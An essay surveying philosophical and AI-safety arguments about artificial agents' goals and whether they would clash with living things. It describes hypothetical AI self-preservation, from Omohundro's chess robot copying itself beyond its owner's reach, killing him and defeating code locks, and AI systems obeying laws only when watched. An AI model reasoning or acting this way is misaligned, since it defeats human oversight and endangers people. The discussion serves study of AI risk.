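# What artificial agents would want, and whether it would agree with the interests of living things

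## Goals, interests and what living things need

An artificial agent is a non-biological system that acts on its beliefs about the world to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A program that finds and books flights is a simple example. For about two decades, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what far more capable agents would want, what surroundings would suit them, and whether they would interfere with humans and other living things. For most of that time they had no capable system to study, so much of the literature consists of reasoning from definitions, and writers use the same few words to mean different things.

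### What makes something an agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory of action is that a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. The desire supplies a goal and the belief supplies a way to reach it. This theory fits people well but is harder to apply to a bacterium or a computer program, because philosophers disagree about what it would take for either to have a belief. Software engineers mostly avoid the problem. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that they use "agentic AI" for programs that pursue goals with some autonomy and use tools to do so, without implying anything about intentions.

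A looser account of agency doesn't require states of mind. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. A thermostat arguably meets all four, but the paper argues that whether it does depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the boundary and which goals count as meaningful.

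*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a sharper test, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would lie in the same place even if the pipe were too wide for it to block. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can head for a square to its left or one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the probability of cheese on the right fell to 0.1, these two figures would swap, and a mouse that learned of the change and headed left would pass the test.

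A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent because it would not act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most systems that learn by trial, error and numerical reward the same way, because the training process adapts and the finished system does not. This distinction is less clear for language models, which will often adjust without retraining when a user tells them that a command now has the opposite effect.

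A stricter account requires an agent to keep itself going by metabolism. Bacteria qualify, with continued existence as their built-in goal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that artificial systems do not. This account seems too narrow for questions about what machines might do to the world, but it does identify a real difference, since organisms have a stake in their own survival by nature. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, though it might still care about surviving as a means to something else.

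### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps to achieve a final goal. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of a person who wants a dog because she wants a companion. Owning the dog is both a goal and a means to companionship. One way to find out how much she wants the dog for itself would be to see whether she still wants it after a friend moves in. If the wish fades, it was instrumental, but if it remains, she wanted the dog partly for its own sake.

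The distinction matters to anyone who has to live alongside the agent. If a machine keeps people alive because it needs their labour, it loses that reason once something else can do the work with fewer resources. It would still have a reason to keep them alive if it valued human lives for their own sake.

### Where an AI system's goals come from

Present AI systems get their goals in three ways. The simplest is for a designer to write the goal down. A route planner, for example, contains code that scores each route by travel time and looks for the lowest score, so anyone who reads code can see what the program is for.

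A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, consists largely of a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Developers run it on examples or tasks, score its output, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers slightly towards better scores, repeating this many times. The developers write the scoring rule, but they don't write the finished network's goal, if it has one, which is whatever tendency happened to score well. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot and scores it from photographs of the floor. A robot that aims to get the floor clean and one that aims to make it look clean in photographs would earn almost the same scores, so the training does little to favour the goal the company intended.

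Nobody can find the network's goal by looking inside it, as one can with the route planner, because the numbers shape its behaviour jointly. Watching what it does doesn't fully reveal the goal either. Abel and colleagues recall a classical result from research on inferring goals from actions: a reward of zero for everything, meaning complete indifference, is consistent with any behaviour. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees looks from outside like a device whose goal is 20 degrees. To infer a goal, an observer has to add an assumption, such as that the simplest goal that explains the behaviour is the right one, and a different assumption may lead to a different goal. Testers can rule out some goals by changing the circumstances, for instance by removing the robot's camera to see whether it still sweeps, but they can only try the changes they think of.

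The third route is a prompt, the text that a developer or user gives a language model at the time of use. It might be one line asking for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, or several pages of standing instructions. A prompt is as easy to read as the route planner's code. But the network follows it only because training made it follow instructions, and training also determines what it does when the prompt doesn't cover something, such as whether it may lie to the airline to get a discount. So a prompted goal depends on a trained one. The trained goal may be helpfulness for its own sake or something else that helpfulness happened to serve during training, and the two look alike in ordinary use.

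### Three senses of a machine's interests

People speak of a machine's "interests" in at least three senses, and arguments go wrong when they slide between them.

The word can mean what the machine prefers, or picks when it has a choice, which experimenters can measure. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared the preferences that language models stated with the choices they made while moving around a virtual environment, and found that the two generally agreed. This agreement is some evidence that the preferences are stable, but weaker evidence about what underlies them, since the same training produced both the statements and the choices.

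A machine's "interests" can also mean whatever would help it reach its goals. A system can be wrong about this or have no view on it. A route planner, for example, has no preference about maps, but an accurate map helps it and a power cut stops it.

The remaining sense is welfare, meaning what is good for the machine itself, if anything is. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, argues that a person's good differs even from what she rationally values. For example, someone may wear herself out for a cause she believes in. Welfare is also a familiar idea for animals. Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, holds that they have biological, psychological and social interests just as humans do, even if humans have more numerous and varied sources of satisfaction.

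Researchers disagree about whether any machine has a welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents (language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan) have one, and that this does not depend on consciousness. They do not claim to have proved it, but they think the uncertainty is reason enough to rethink how people treat such systems. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that welfare requires sentience, the capacity to feel. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* contends that the leading versions of the leading theories of well-being do not imply that any current system has it. Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, writes about earlier machines and distinguishes two kinds of interests. Psychological interests require the capacity for attitudes. Something could have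 "teleo" interests merely because its organisation serves an end, as a plant's does. Basl found no evidence of attitudes in the machines he considered, and thought that any teleo interests they had made no practical difference to how people should treat them.

The dispute over whether machines have welfare matters much more for what people owe them than for whether they would clash with living things, because a machine with no welfare can still take over a valley for its solar panels. To study such clashes, it is useful to define interests broadly enough to include those of organisms. In this sense, something's interests are whatever would help it get what it values or needs, whether or not it knows this.

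### Aligned values and compatible interests

An agent's values are aligned when it wants what humans want it to want. Its interests are compatible with those of living things when each can get what it needs, whether or not they value the same things. For example, beekeeping can suit both the bees and the beekeeper, even though the bees share none of the beekeeper's aims.

Misaligned values and conflict with the interests of living things can each occur without the other. An agent whose sole final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, might run on a computer far from Earth. Its values would be nowhere near aligned with people's, but it would take nothing that anyone needs. Another agent might faithfully serve people who want cheap electricity and don't care about frogs, and drain the marshes to build power stations. Its values would match what those people want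 of it, but the frogs would lose their home.

Unlike alignment, compatibility also depends on circumstances. If the pi-calculating agent runs short of material and Earth is the nearest supply, its interests stop being compatible with those of living things, even though its goal has not changed.

Economists lay out situations like this in a payoff table. Suppose machines can either expand their works or hold back. The numbers below are invented. In each pair, the first number shows how well the machines do and the second shows how well living things do.

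| Interests | Example | Machines expand | Machines hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Both need the same valley | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Independent | The machines build on a barren asteroid | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Complementary | The machines supply power to people, who repair the machines | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the valley, one side's gain is the other's loss. With the asteroid, living things score 2 whatever the machines do, and with the shared power supply both sides do better if the machines expand. Real situations usually mix these cases. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If holding back from the valley left the machines with 2.9 rather than 0, the interests would still be opposed, but even a slight concern for living things could change the machines' choice. In the table, only the machines choose, but as long as people can cut off the power, the outcome also depends on what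 people do.

### What living things need from Earth

The second number in each pair is easier to estimate than the first, because biologists know in outline what life requires.

Cells depend on chemical reactions in liquid water. Ice crystals tear them open, and too much heat makes their proteins lose their shape. Some microbes at deep-sea vents grow in water hotter than 100 °C, which the pressure keeps liquid. But most animals and plants are active only between about 0 and 50 °C, and a given species usually has a narrower range. Humans hold their bodies at about 37 °C partly by sweating. In fully humid air above roughly 35 °C, sweat no longer cools them, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually overheat.

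Nearly all life depends on sunlight. Plants, algae and some bacteria use it to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and almost every food chain starts with these organisms. The same process releases oxygen, which makes up about 21 percent of the air and which nearly all animals breathe. Even at deep-sea vents, where microbes live on chemical energy, many animals depend on oxygen that organisms near the surface made using sunlight.

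Beyond these general conditions, each species needs a habitat, a place with the right food, shelter and room to breed. Requirements can be very specific. Salmon lay their eggs in clean gravel under running water, and many kinds of fig tree depend on one or a few species of wasp for pollination. Because organisms supply many of these conditions for one another, damage to one part of the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the air, water and soil they live in) tends to spread to others.

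An organism can have these needs without wanting anything. Drought is bad for an oak even though the oak has no preferences. Many animals have motives that track their needs, and Bostrom would expect the same of an intelligent alien, since evolution tends to produce creatures that care about food, air, temperature and injury. He points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. It also need not breathe, so a machine could, up to a point, change the air or the climate beyond what life can tolerate without harming itself.

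### Two theses and four views

Much of the argument about what artificial agents would want starts from two claims Bostrom made in the same paper. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

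People who accept both often expect conflict by default (the opposed row of the table), because they think a capable agent will have a use for matter and energy that living things depend on, whatever its final goals are. Others expect machines to move into space, where they would find sunlight and room without having to compete for them, so the two sides' interests would be largely independent. A third view is that machines and living things would each supply something the other lacks, which would make their interests complementary. The last view, which has no row in the table, is that machines would have no goals opposed to ours to begin with, either because they would have no wants of their own or because great intelligence would bring better goals with it.

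## The view that almost any goal leads to conflict with living things

People who expect conflict by default think capable machines would probably take or spoil what living things need, even if nobody had designed them to. They don't usually assume that the machines would hate living things. Some start from an agent's goals and work out what it would need to achieve them. Others start from competition among AI systems and ask which kinds would spread.

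### Whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

The reasoning from goals would fail if every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care about living things, so its defenders rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His case for it depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A program that searches for plans can look for ways to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and making it better at searching doesn't change its goal.

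One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that these would move it to act well. David Hume would have rejected this, because he thought beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely good at planning without ever forming moral beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, including scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

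Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay clever for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down couldn't function at all. He sets such cases aside and describes an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal its makers plug into it. No real computer could run this agent, but one can imagine asking it to design a practical agent with the same goal. Anyone who denies orthogonality has to say that for some goals this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, vast resources and every motive to succeed. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, especially since human beings already include saints, serial killers and people who ate parts of themselves.

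These arguments are fairly convincing about which agents could exist, but they don't help much in predicting which agents people will build. Armstrong points out that the first human-level systems will come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He wrote that in 2012, before developers began training agents on huge amounts of human writing, and the claim is less obvious now.

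### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that some of an agent's behaviour can be predicted even if it could have almost any goal. In his view, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot that cares only about chess.

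A chess-playing robot has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this. The formal version of the argument uses expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a score. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's score by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total.

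For example, suppose the robot would win 1,000 games over the next year if it kept running, but there is a 30 percent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 wins. If it uses five games' worth of time to copy itself to a computer that the owner can't reach, it can expect 995, so it copies itself. Now suppose the attempt might fail, and the owner would scrap the robot if it did. Copying would then be the better choice only if the chance of success were more than about 70 percent, since 0.70 × 995 is roughly 700. A weak robot may therefore not try to resist, even though it has the same reason to do so as a strong one.

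Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the example. If the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to kill him. It also has a reason to get more computing power and money for chess books and tutors, which it could get by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Since most matter and energy lie beyond Earth, a capable enough system would also explore space, and would hurry because whoever arrives first can keep others out.

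The robot would guard its goal too. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well as chess, it would resist, because its future self would then play less chess. It would also want to improve itself, since a better search algorithm would help it win more games from then on. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) doubts that programmers could prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code. A clever system would treat the lock as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it couldn't do itself.

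The talk also makes the more ambitious claim that self-improving systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economics textbooks. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could keep spending money to travel in circles without ever being better off by their own standards. Rivals could exploit this, so an agent that can edit itself has a reason to remove such loops. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent loses little by being somewhat inconsistent if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it, or if it refuses to bet. It also saves the effort of making its preferences consistent.

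Omohundro recognises that the details of a goal matter. If the programmers told the robot to make its internal count of wins as high as possible, it could raise the number without playing. So the chess example assumes that the robot's goal concerns games outside itself. It also assumes that the robot looks far enough ahead for it to matter whether it will be running next year. Ordinary chess software only picks the best move in the current position, so whether it will be running next year doesn't affect its choice.

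### Bostrom's five convergent goals

Bostrom develops the same idea with more qualifications. He prefers the term "convergent instrumental goals" to "drives" because "drive" suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they feel a drive to do it. He derives five such goals, each with exceptions, assuming only that the agent's final goal concerns the future.

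| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with G | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | If the agent still exists later, it can act to bring G about | A copy or a successor would pursue G equally well |
| Keeping its final goals | The agent's future self will work for G only if it still wants G | Others would make better deals with an agent that had visibly changed its goals |
| Better reasoning | The agent will choose better ways to reach G | It can get reliable advice, or thinking costs more than it gains |
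| Better technology | The same materials and energy yield more of G | Development costs more than the technology will return |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any G | They are too expensive to collect, or equally powerful agents already hold them |

For software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as something with the same goal carries on. Better reasoning may also stop being useful to an agent. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

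The fifth goal matters most to living things. Bostrom expects resources to become much easier to obtain as technology improves. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself from local material and sends the copies onwards, it can settle a large part of the reachable universe with a single launch. Even resources of marginal value might then be worth collecting. This prediction applies only to an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. He says it is much harder to work out what an agent would have reason to do if it were unsure whether it had rivals. Other researchers have since tried to prove theorems about convergence, and critics dispute how far the theorems apply to real systems.

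### From the digits of pi to the Sun's light

A harmless-looking goal could turn into a demand for energy and matter. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Suppose it starts on one computer. A trillion digits take up about 0.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but the digits never end, so the agent eventually fills the drive. A second drive would let it store more digits, and a faster processor would let it calculate them sooner. A warehouse full of drives and processors would be better still, and would need a power station to run it.

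At each step, the agent gets extra equipment if it expects to produce more digits with it than without it, even after accounting for the effort of getting it. The goal has no stopping point. After covering some land with solar panels, the agent would notice that Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. It could catch most of the rest with a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of collectors around the Sun, built with material from planets and asteroids.

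Living things matter to the agent only as material or obstacles. It values a forest by the digits that the land, wood and water could help to calculate, minus the resources needed to clear it. The agent isn't hostile to the trees, but its goal gives it no reason to count their loss against clearing the forest.

A more modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9 percent sure that the count is right and every clip meets the specification. Another check might raise this to 99.99 percent, and a third would raise it a little more. If the agent has nothing else to do and checking has no downside, it will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with. An agent that cared only about its home planet might likewise collect resources far away to build stronger defences around it.

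This argument assumes that the agent loses nothing by checking again. If designers gave the paperclip agent even a small aversion to using energy, it would stop once another check was worth less to it than the energy required. So the argument shows that limiting the goal isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show that a limited agent is impossible. The argument from pi to the Sun also assumes that the agent is capable enough to do all this, that people can't stop it, and that it has no concern at all for living things. Bostrom allows that such an agent might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, but he warns that it would turn on people as soon as it expected more digits from destroying them.

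### Soares's reasons why indifference would be fatal

Someone might accept all of this and still expect to survive, since Earth holds so little of the universe's resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) responds to that hope. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He considers only a superintelligence that is truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life, and gives several reasons why it would destroy them.

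One is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. The whole biosphere would therefore be worth about ten days of sunlight over the same area, a small gain that the machines could make only once. Soares thinks an indifferent agent would take it anyway. The agent needn't choose between the biosphere and the Sun, so it would burn the biosphere if that gave more energy than it took to gather. An early boost could also matter a great deal to an agent racing to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. His test doesn't consider whether the machines that gather wood could be doing something more useful. An agent with plenty of machines could eventually do both, but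 one in a hurry might not gather the wood first.

He also argues that an agent could kill everything on Earth without wanting anything there. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors or took the Sun apart, Earth would freeze. This seems a stronger reason than fuel because the agent would have much more to gain, but it depends on technology that nobody has and on the agent leaving no gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

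Soares's remaining reason applies specifically to people. If they have built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The first could guard against this by watching everyone forever, or by designing everything it makes to withstand whatever people might build next. Soares expects that killing people would be easier, but he gives no figures to support this.

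Soares argues that people could not rely on being useful to survive. He compares them to horses, whose numbers fell sharply when the car arrived. Cows have done better, but only because nobody can yet turn their raw material into something that serves people better than a cow does. A sufficiently capable machine could take a person apart and build a better worker or trading partner from the same atoms. The remaining horses are mostly kept because people like them, and Soares accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would spare humans.

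Much therefore depends on whether an AI would care even slightly. Soares thinks that getting it to care a little, in a way that would last as it became more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely, though he doesn't argue for this at length in the post. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that sparing people would require an AI to give up so little that even slight concern could be enough for it to do so.

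### How training could produce the wrong goals

No company is trying to build an indifferent AI, and neither orthogonality nor convergence explains why anyone would end up with one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares try to explain this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out and criticises their argument.

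Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers can't read a trained system's goals from its numbers. They argue that training for success tends to produce something that behaves as if it wants things. A chess program that loses its queen usually loses the game, so training produces programs that protect the queen. They think a system trained to succeed at long, varied tasks would similarly learn to push towards outcomes and get round obstacles. Businesses want this behaviour when they ask for more autonomous agents.

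To explain why an AI system would push towards the wrong outcomes, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare its training with human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food because it helped them survive and have children. People now eat ice cream and Doritos, which do little for survival. The taste matched what selection rewarded only in the surroundings where it evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained to be helpful and honest to acquire tastes that likewise fit its training. Once it is capable enough to create new options for itself, what it likes best could be something quite strange, with no people in it.

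Kraus objects that this comparison leaves out the engineers. Nobody supervised human evolution, paused it to check on it, devised tests, or made changes before letting it continue. AI companies can do all of these things, and they also have to sell useful products and obey laws. He argues that an analogy with an unsupervised process can't establish that a supervised one will fail, though he does not claim that these differences make alignment easy.

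Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill them. A method that works on those may fail on the first system that could kill them, just as a spacecraft may pass every test on Earth and break down near Mars. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp difference between the two kinds of system. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation could give people useful evidence about the next. This seems the right point to challenge, because the ice-cream comparison makes unintended goals plausible but doesn't show how far they would be from the intended ones, or whether testers would notice in time.

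### Competition as a source of selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. His argument, which doesn't rely on a single agent reasoning its way to power, is based on the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

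Selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some kinds spread faster than others because of their differences (differential success). Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems for different purposes. Developers build new versions by modifying old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. People will copy successful systems and abandon unsuccessful ones, as they did with web browsers. Selection could also work quickly, because developers can make a new version in far less time than a human generation takes to grow up.

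Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 90 AI systems strictly obey the law and 10 are lax, obeying it only when they might get caught. In each round, every strict system leaves one copy and the lax ones leave 1.2 on average. After one round the lax share has risen from 10 percent to 12/102, or about 11.8 percent. It reaches about half after 12 rounds and more than 90 percent after 25. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify applying Darwin's ideas outside biology, describes the change in general terms. When copies are exact, it reads:

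Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for lax, 0 for strict), w is the number of copies a system leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures how much the trait and the number of copies vary together. In the example, the covariance is 0.018 and the average number of copies is 1.02, which gives the rise of about 1.8 percentage points in the first round.

The equation also allows the opposite result. If fines and scandals led customers to avoid lax systems, so that each left only 0.8 copies, lax systems would gradually disappear. The three conditions therefore establish that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. Hendrycks also needs his claim that lax systems have an advantage. He argues that a system willing to break the law when nobody is looking has every option a law-abiding one has, and more. He also thinks firms will hand over more decisions and check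 them less, because rivals that do so will save money. Humans are altruistic partly because they depend on one another, and AI systems may eventually not need people in this way.

All this is plausible, but Hendrycks supports it mostly with stories and examples. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that he offers no formal model, although biology and economics have many he could have adapted. Such a model would have to include how often cheating benefits the cheater, how often people catch it and what happens when they do. Critics who liken AI to domesticated animals, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) does, expect the people choosing systems to favour obedient ones. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could stop the process.

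Hendrycks calls AI behaviour selfish if it spreads the system at the expense of humans, even if the system doesn't intend this. In the same sense, a male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish because he spreads his genes, though he doesn't intend to. Hendrycks says that a system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of his argument, adds the example of systems that help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. Behaviour like this could leave people with less and less influence, but it is very different from burning forests for fuel. For one to lead to the other, selection would have to continue after people had lost control of it.

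Müller, Steels and Szathmáry state this condition explicitly in *Evolvable AI*. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open surroundings without such control. They think evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence, much as a virus can be with no intelligence at all. It could also change faster than a virus because an AI system could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed, according to an account of the work by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network. The researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay entirely under central human control.

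### Landry's argument about self-maintaining machines

The philosopher Forrest Landry applies selection to the physical parts of machines. He thinks machines that can mine, refine, manufacture and repair everything they are made of without human help would eventually make Earth uninhabitable, even if they began with good intentions. Others have restated his argument under the name "substrate-needs convergence".

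Machine parts and living cells need different conditions. Water and oxygen, for example, corrode metal, and computer chip factories use temperatures and poisonous gases that would kill people outside if they weren't contained. If self-maintaining machines spread across the planet, their parts would vary a little through errors and deliberate changes. Some variants would affect their surroundings in ways that helped parts of the same kind last longer or multiply. Those variants would become more common and their effects would build up, even if no machine planned or noticed it.

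Landry argues that even machines built with the goal of keeping Earth habitable could not notice and correct the drift indefinitely. A control system has to detect what its parts are doing, predict the effects and correct them. The parts of a planet-wide industry would interact with one another and with their surroundings in far more ways than any controller could track, and some of the effects it missed would help the parts to spread.

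Cells and machine parts need different things because of their physics and chemistry, and the account of selection follows if the parts vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. The claim that control must eventually fail is much less secure. A controller can keep a few important quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, within limits without predicting every effect, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather. Landry would answer that harmful effects needn't show up in the quantities being measured, and that even rare failures add up over a long enough time. That may be true, but showing it would require an estimate of how fast failures accumulate compared with repairs, and the general argument doesn't include one.

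Machines that need special conditions would not necessarily impose them on the whole planet. People already make computer chips on a wet planet full of oxygen by sealing off the rooms they use. Landry's conclusion requires that, over the long run, changing the surroundings would help machine parts spread more than sealing them out would. It also requires a large population of machines to stay on Earth, where living things are, even though other places may suit them better.

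## The view that machines would move to space and leave Earth to life

Some people expect machines and living things to end up mostly apart because they need different things. Organisms find what they need only on Earth, but machines need energy and materials, and sunlight at least is far more plentiful in space. If machines moved there, the situation would be like the barren asteroid in the payoff table. Writers have described such a future since at least the 1990s, although some didn't expect the separation to last.

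### Why machine industry might leave Earth

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, explained the machines' move to space mainly through economics. He expected robots to run entire companies by around 2050, while people voted themselves an income from taxes on those companies. Voters would heavily tax large, dangerous plants on Earth. But the companies would need enormous experiments to invent products faster than their rivals, so they would move this research into space. Moravec pointed out that a sunlit vacuum kills organisms but suits electronics and optics. A company could send a small "seed" colony of machines to an asteroid, where it would grow using local material and energy.

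These machines would still serve customers on Earth, but if a company failed, its space division might carry on alone. Moravec called such survivors "Exes". He used the same word for people who had turned themselves into machines, because the laws he proposed would make them leave Earth. Exes would trade, merge and occasionally consume one another. As the machines redesigned themselves, the laws that people had built into the companies would constrain them less and less. Moravec thought most Exes would stay decent, since a reputation for honesty is valuable to something that lives very long. That gives an Ex a reason to treat its trading partners well, but people on Earth might have nothing it wanted to buy.

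In this story, the machines leave partly because people can still tax and regulate them. If people lost that power, the machines would have one less reason to go.

Martin Rees, formerly Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicts in *The Future of Spaceflight*, a speech from May 2024, that pioneers on Mars will be badly adapted to the planet and beyond the reach of regulators, so they will redesign themselves with genetic engineering and machine parts. Their descendants might become entirely inorganic. They would then need no atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures. Rees had already called the biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, published in Nautilus in 2015. In a *New Scientist* article quoted in *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans*, he concluded that Earth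 would no longer attract such beings and that they would be "likely to leave our descendants undisturbed".

Rees's inorganic beings come into existence away from Earth and never compete with anyone for land here. He doesn't offer the same reassurance about the systems that companies now train in data centres on Earth. In the 2024 speech, he said that human survival would depend on AI remaining benevolent. In a 2017 speech, reproduced in Highfield's *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*, he said that a machine with a mind of its own might treat humans as an encumbrance.

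The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a widely used type of neural network, gives resources as the main reason machines would move to space. At a conference in 2016, he predicted trillions of self-copying robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. In April 2017 he told the *Guardian* that AIs would see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere", as quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017). That June he told a United Nations summit that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He expected AI to set its own goals and expand where humans could not follow.

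Schmidhuber said in April 2017 that nobody had reason to worry, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. People sometimes read him as promising that humans will be safe, but his reason was that the spread of intelligence through the galaxy would be wonderful, and someone could agree with that while expecting people to die in the process. He was blunter in 2011, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he said he expected users to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans, and thought physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals prevailed.

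These predictions often assume that machines would take no interest in living things. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which simulates how common different kinds of intelligence might be in the galaxy, explicitly assumes that an AI would ignore an unrelated biological species, or at most study it, because the species would be neither a threat nor a resource. This may be reasonable for two civilisations that meet by chance in space, but it seems much less so for people on Earth, who could build a rival AI and who live where machines would first get their metal and energy.

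### Bardi's treeline

In 2026 the chemist Ugo Bardi gave the idea of separate habitats an ecological basis in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay that credits Anthropic's AI system Claude as co-author. It begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into the same flask with the same food, and one died out. The general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species can't live together indefinitely if the same resource limits both.

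Gause also found two *Paramecium* species that could share a tube. One fed mainly on bacteria floating near the top and the other on yeast that had settled at the bottom. Both survived, though each in smaller numbers than it reached alone.

Bardi thinks exclusion applies to AI because developers copy the systems that do well and discard the others. AIs and people would compete mostly for land, since solar panels and crops both need it. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and nothing biological would survive. Bardi considers this avoidable and compares the situation to a mountainside, where trees usually outcompete grass by shading it. Above a certain altitude, the cold stops trees from moving nutrients between their roots and leaves, so grass grows there without competition from them.

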